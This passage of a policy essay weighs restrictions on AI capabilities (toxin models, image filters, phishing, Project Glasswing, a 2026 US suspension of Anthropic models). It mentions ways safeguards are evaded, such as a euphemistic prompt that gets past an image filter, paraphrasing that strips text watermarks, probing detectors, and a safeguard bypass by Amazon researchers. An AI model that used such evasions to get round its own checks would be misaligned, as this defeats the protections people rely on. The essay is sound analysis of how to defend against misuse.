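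Company safeguards also do nothing about freely available biological models, which was the difficulty with MegaSyn too. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled bioweapons, told Owens that open tools and data worry her more than the proprietary ones that drug companies already guard. Her team proposes tiered access to the most dangerous datasets, so that only legitimate scientists can use them. This could make it harder to train a dangerous model, but it would not restrict data that people have already copied. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, likewise sees managed access and DNA screening as layers of one defence.

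### Harmful images

Anderljung and Hazell discuss two kinds of harmful image, pornographic pictures of real people who did not consent and fakes meant to mislead the public. People could make both with Photoshop, but it took time and the results usually reached few viewers. Image models make realistic fakes easy to produce, and social media can spread them widely.

The simplest restriction is to refuse prompts that contain certain words. Anderljung and Hazell expect such filters to block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. A ban on the word "breast" may block a picture of someone swimming breaststroke. In early 2023 DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell also point out that a user who wants a bloody picture can evade the filter by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

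They turn instead to measures that make a harmful image easier to deal with later, such as watermarks and fingerprints. They also suggest that developers train a classifier to recognise images their model produces. This could work even for an open-weight model, whose users can delete a watermarking step. The developer would keep the classifier on its servers so that people trying to evade it could not study it. The developer would presumably also have to limit who can submit images, since anyone with unlimited access could keep altering a picture until the classifier no longer recognised it.

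Anderljung and Hazell want developers to hold back the broad release of an image model until such safeguards exist. This leaves users free to generate whatever images they like once the model is out, but it gives developers a reason to delay publishing the weights.

Detecting AI-generated images helps more against deception than against sexual abuse. Labeling a picture of a politician as AI-generated makes it much less misleading, but the same label on a fake nude leaves the victim just as exposed to classmates or colleagues, who may already have known it was fake. Detection helps with these images only if the platform then removes them, and some people will have seen them by then.

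The European Union has intervened at an earlier stage by banning AI "nudification" apps, which make nude pictures out of ordinary photographs. It added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, and the ban began to apply on December 2. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

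This fits Anderljung and Hazell's view of DeepNude. Their doubts about filters concern general-purpose models, where a blunt rule also blocks harmless images, such as those of swimmers or funny hats. A ban on undressing apps can be worthwhile even if it prevents only part of the harm.

The ban will probably prevent only part of the harm. A teenager who would have used an app they saw advertised may well give up if the app disappears, but someone who can run an open image model at home does not need the app. The ban is also too new for anyone to know how well governments will enforce it. Platforms will still have to find and remove images people make by other means.

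### Phishing

Spear phishing used to take a lot of work, because the attacker had to research each target and write a message that seemed to come from someone the target trusted. Even simple AI reduced this work. Anderljung and Hazell cite SNAP_R, a 2018 system that wrote phishing tweets tailored to each recipient. In a small experiment, it worked much faster than a human and got a similar share of people to click.

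A developer can't easily stop a model from writing phishing emails, because what makes them harmful is often not in the text. Suppose a user asks for a friendly email telling a customer that their subscription is about to expire and inviting them to renew through a link. Marketing departments send such emails every day. The email becomes phishing when the sender is an impostor and the link leads to a fake login page, but the request may mention neither. A filter strict enough to block the impostor's request would also block the marketing department's. Anderljung and Hazell add that a motivated attacker could probably retrain a model to write the emails anyway.

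Anderljung and Hazell still see some use for structured access, since a company that runs its own model can monitor accounts for suspicious requests. It could also watermark text by making the model slightly favour certain words. An attacker could remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the message. Developers could counter this by sharing their detectors, so that each could notice when someone used its model to remove another model's watermark. That would require cooperation from every developer whose model can paraphrase an email, including those that publish their weights.

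Defending against phishing at the inbox avoids most of these problems, and Anderljung and Hazell think it may be the most effective approach. An email provider can check whether the sender's address imitates one in the recipient's contacts, but the model's developer cannot. The provider also doesn't need to know whether a model wrote the message, which helps now that many people write ordinary emails with AI.

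Later experiments support both their concern about the attack and their preference for this defence. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and measured how many clicked a link:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
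| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

With around 25 people per group, the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person, so the study is too small to rank the three kinds of tailored email. The gap between them and the generic email is too large to dismiss. The automated system also researched the targets itself, and the information it found was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Its main advantage over the experts is its lower cost. By the study's estimate, automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when attackers target many people.

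The same study tested language models as detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, identified well over 90% of phishing emails, including some that people had taken for harmless, with few false positives. Real inboxes contain far more legitimate mail than this test did, so even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. But a false alarm does little harm if the provider only shows a warning. Both attackers and defenders have much better models now, and Anderljung and Hazell's question of which side gains more remains open.

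### How the verdicts compare

The case for restricting the model is strongest for toxins, weaker for harmful images and weakest for phishing, because the likely harm decreases and the defences available after misuse improve. A chemical weapon can kill people before anyone can respond. A platform can remove an image, but often only after it has done some damage. An email filter can stop a phishing message before anyone reads it. So Anderljung and Hazell would block a drug-discovery model's most toxic outputs, mark an image model's pictures, and mostly just monitor a language model for suspicious accounts.

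The ranking has exceptions. One fake nude does far less harm than a chemical attack, but of the products in these cases, only the nudification app deserves an outright ban, because it has so little legitimate value. Phishing can also do much more damage than a typical scam. Anderljung and Hazell quote former US Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson as saying that the most devastating attacks by sophisticated actors often begin with spear phishing.

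A developer also can't always treat the cases separately. The same language model may write phishing emails and answer questions about viruses, and the decision whether to release its weights applies to both uses. Phishing alone would rarely justify keeping the weights private, but a serious risk of biological misuse might, and the developer could then monitor for phishing as well.

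## How the framework was received and how it fits the restrictions of 2026

Little evidence connects Anderljung and Hazell's 2023 paper to any policy. Its clearest documented use is in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which has Anderljung as senior author and cites the paper for the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, under the name "Use-Misuse Tradeoff". The Social Science Research Council lists the 2025 journal version by Anderljung and colleagues in a citation library, but the listing is not evidence of influence.

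GovAI researchers had an obvious chance to promote the framework when NIST, the US standards institute, drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. Five of them, including Schuett, Williams and Anderljung, sent comments. Their submission, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, cites dozens of works but not the 2023 paper.

In its draft, NIST asks developers to match their safeguards to the risk of misuse, deploy a model only when they manage that risk adequately, and watch for misuse afterwards. This is compatible with the 2023 framework, but most risk management is too, so the similarity doesn't show that the framework influenced the draft. The draft is mainly for developers, so it leaves out most of the defences that Anderljung and Hazell prefer, such as email filters.

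The comments move away from the 2023 formula. Schuett and colleagues think estimates of the probability and severity of harm are still too unreliable to base deployment decisions on. They want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and to deploy those above a set level only with adequate safeguards. They list weighing harms against benefits as one of several ways to set that level. They stay closer to the 2023 paper on open-weight models, advising developers to consider alternatives to publishing weights and not to publish the weights of a model more capable than any existing one.

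### Adaptation as a complement to restriction

Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions on capabilities will become less effective, so society also needs to adapt. They define societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking its development and spread as given. They compare it to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars or more, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore reach more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually private individuals.

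Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, and when a model's weights leak, people can remove the safeguards. The weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving the model to researchers on request.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Whichever model a spear phishing attacker uses, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise suspicious emails, and keep some false documents on its servers to mislead thieves.

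Bernardi and colleagues' categories differ from those of the 2023 paper in one important respect. They count limits on the key resources for an attack as adaptation, because these limits do not act on the AI model. Anderljung and Hazell had classed checks on chemical synthesis as capability interventions, since the checks limit what an attacker can do. DNA synthesis screening would likewise move from capability intervention to adaptation under the later scheme.

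The newer division is more useful for planning because it separates measures that become less effective when a model spreads from measures that keep working. It also means a call for "more adaptation" can include checks that would count as restrictions in the 2023 paper.

Adaptation can also change the result of the 2023 test, because investment can make inadequate defences sufficient. A restriction justified this year may therefore not be justified in two years.

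### How much time a restriction buys

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner develops the point about falling costs by distinguishing rules aimed at the most advanced models from rules aimed at a fixed level of capability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can track the few organisations able to build them. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. Toner says that something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

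She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil. Similarly, a permanent effort to keep a fixed AI capability from spreading would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to strengthen defences. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer and better forecasts of which capabilities are coming. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or if utilities take too long to improve their security.

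Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton give a different argument for later defences in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the main defences against misuse should lie downstream of the model, because it often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. Anderljung and Hazell reach a similar conclusion about phishing. Their argument is less persuasive for a request to make a pathogen more transmissible, which is alarming in almost any context.

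Neither work is a reply to the 2023 paper. Toner responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. Anderljung and Hazell propose a narrower approach, which is compatible with Toner's support for targeted delays.

The best answer to the objection that capabilities spread anyway is that delay helps if defenders use the time. Suppose a new hacking capability would cost its victims 10 billion dollars a year until defenders repair the flaws it exploits, which takes two years. Releasing it to everyone immediately would cost 20 billion dollars. Giving defenders a year's head start would halve that, provided they begin at once. If they wait for the public release, the restriction only postpones the 20 billion dollars of damage by a year. The 2023 formula has no term for time, so users can't distinguish these outcomes with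 it unless they separately work out how much harm the delay prevents.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to provide a head start of this kind on April 7, 2026. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

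The potential harm was large. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes part of this account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and calls the programme "a fantastic PR move". But attackers must also exploit the flaws they find. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, they have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, and Mythos stands out because it can exploit them without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model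 to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. So the model could have made attacks much more common even if Schneier is right about its ability to find flaws.

The alternatives to withholding the model were weak at the time. The main downstream defence is to patch the software, but users often take weeks or months to install a patch after its release. A filter on the model would have been less restrictive, but Anthropic acknowledged in its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

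The restriction was well targeted in that it kept Mythos Preview from most attackers while letting the owners of critical software use it. But it was also crude, because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model and the public lost its help with everything unrelated to security too. Just Security reports that at least one unauthorised group still got in through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how many flaws defenders fixed. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers:

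| Severe open-source vulnerabilities, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 14% of the 530 severe flaws reported to them, some of which Anthropic had reported without a human check. Anthropic points out that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably misses some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

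Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general release, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The two figures cover different kinds of flaw, but they suggest that a shortage of people limited repairs more than a lack of access to the best model did.

Anthropic supplied most of these numbers, and outsiders have had trouble checking them. Schneier complains that the company withholds details and asks for trust. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and found many discrepancies and unreliable dates, though it considers AI tools very useful for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a reason to withhold some details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but that doesn't explain the unreliable dates.

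### Who gets a head start

The launch partners were mostly large American companies. Just Security objects that schools, hospitals and utilities were left with old systems and no access, and may have to move to services run by the few companies with access. European governments questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

Anthropic answered part of this objection by widening access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access, including providers of power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and it expected many competitors to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Vetting a few hundred organisations at a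 time would therefore reach only a small share of defenders before those models arrived.

A later change deals with this problem better. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the successor model in the background. The customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but can't ask the model to write an attack. Many more defenders can benefit this way without Anthropic trusting each of them with the model itself. The separation is imperfect, because an attacker can also learn where to look from a detailed description of a flaw. Anthropic therefore intends its own scanner for code that the customer owns.

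In October Anthropic divided its access programme for security professionals into three tiers, each with different permissions. This makes the restriction more precise, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Just Security calls the Glasswing model promising but says it leaves too much to individual companies' judgement.

### The June directive

The second restriction came from the US government. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check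 nationality in real time, so it blocked access for every customer.

Access returned in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were the first to get Mythos 5 back:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
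| June 26 | No customers | Approved US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. On the evidence Anthropic has published, the added harm was small, since eight other models could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The government may have had other evidence but has not published any.

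A brief suspension would have been easier to defend. At first nobody knew how far the bypass reached, and Anthropic can restore access to a model on its own servers but can't undo a serious attack. But Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks, even though less drastic measures were available. During that time, Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

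The order's worst failing was its lack of targeting. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, so even with perfect enforcement by Anthropic, the order would have cut off a British hospital's security team without stopping American criminals. Suppose foreigners were responsible for 80% of the misuse and 60% of the legitimate use. Barring them would give a Targetedness Ratio of only 1.33, and the ban would break even only if the model did at least three-quarters as much harm as good.

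In practice the order excluded everyone, so it could pass the 2023 test only if Fable 5 did more harm than good, which it almost certainly didn't. The chip export controls that Anderljung and Hazell discuss are easier to direct at particular users, because a chip is a physical object that someone has to ship.

Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, also criticized the order as inconsistent, pointing out that the government was willing to export advanced AI chips to China but not to let British people use the best American models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect the government to believe it. Kahn reports that Girnus also noted that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as the limits on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

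Both restrictions concentrate power, one in a company and the other in the government. Glasswing lets the company choose which defenders get a head start. The June order showed that the government could take a product away from all its users within hours, without publishing its reasons. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wants the law to set out a transparent process.

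Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One criterion, missing from the 2023 conditions, is how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. The Amazon method would have scored low on this criterion. But the companies drafting the scale also develop or sell access to the models it would cover, so a government would have good reason to check their scores.
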